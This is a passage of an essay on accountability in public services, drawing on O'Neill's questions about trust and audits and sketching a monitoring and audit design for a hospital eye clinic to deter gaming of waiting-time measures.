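The second question is close to the minister's problem. O'Neill points out that someone who knows little about computers can still judge a shop's guarantee, and that a good audit is the same kind of indirect evidence. It lets non-experts decide whether to rely on experts. Many systems fail to provide such evidence. A hospital may publish a long report that only specialists can read, or a school league table may be simple only because it treats all subjects as equally hard to pass.

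Part of her evidence is weak. She cites opinion polls that recorded falling trust as accountability became stricter, but she also argues, convincingly, that such polls are poor evidence, because people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want operations from them. Other things could also have made people more suspicious in those years, and the targets she criticised did some good. Her two questions are still useful, because a target can pass the first and fail the second. The four-hour target got patients seen sooner, but the published percentage did not show which hospitals were leaving people outside in ambulances.

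### A design for one eye clinic

Suppose the minister wants to oversee a hospital eye clinic that gives 10,000 appointments a year, 3,000 to new patients and 7,000 for follow-ups. At each appointment, the doctor records a date by which the patient should next be seen. New patients get their first such date when they are referred. For the first year, the clinic only collects the figures, to give the minister a baseline.

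From the second year, the clinic is judged mainly on how many days late it sees patients. Each late day counts more for patients at higher risk of losing their sight. It counts the same for new and follow-up patients at equal risk, so the clinic gains nothing by cancelling follow-ups to see new patients. There is no pass mark, so further delay still counts against the clinic when a patient is already 60 days late. The reward is modest, perhaps some money for equipment.

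Doctors can game this measure most easily by setting later dates. A doctor who writes "six months" instead of "four months" makes the clinic look more punctual, but the patient may lose their sight. The minister cannot judge which date is right, but can have an eye specialist from another region read 50 sets of notes and set a date for each patient without seeing the one the clinic chose. The minister can then compare the two lists without any medical knowledge.

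| Possible problem | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors set dates too late | 50 sets of notes, chosen at random | Eye specialist from elsewhere |
| Staff falsify appointment records | 60 records from one month, drawn after the year ends | Independent auditor |
| Patients disappear from the list | Phone calls to 100 patients, including some no longer on it | Trained callers |
| Staff know of a problem that nobody records | Visits on two random days | An eye specialist and a layperson |
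| Patients lose their sight because of delays | Review of every reported case | Eye specialists |

If 5 per cent of that month's records are false, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If 3 per cent of patients have been lost or had their appointments moved without being told, 100 calls have the same chance of reaching at least one of them. On the visits, the inspectors ask to see the ten patients who have waited longest past their date, and have the clinic explain each delay. The layperson talks to the receptionists, who probably know which appointments the clinic keeps cancelling.

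The clinic reports every patient who may have lost sight because of a delay. The number of reports never affects the clinic's reward, because that would give staff a reason to stop reporting. Specialists review each case immediately, and six cases in a year trigger an outside inquiry. If a clinic of this size normally has two such cases a year, chance alone would trigger an inquiry roughly once in 60 years. A clinic with four times the normal rate would face an inquiry in about four years out of five.

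The routine checks take about 90 hours a year, if each set of notes takes half an hour, each record 15 minutes, each call ten minutes, and each visit a working day for two people. About 40 of those hours need an eye specialist, who could otherwise see about 120 patients. That loss matters in a specialty that is short of doctors, though it is only a little over 1 per cent of the clinic's appointments. If the outside specialist's dates match the clinic's for several years, the minister could reasonably have fewer notes read. The clinic should not know in advance in which years fewer will be read.
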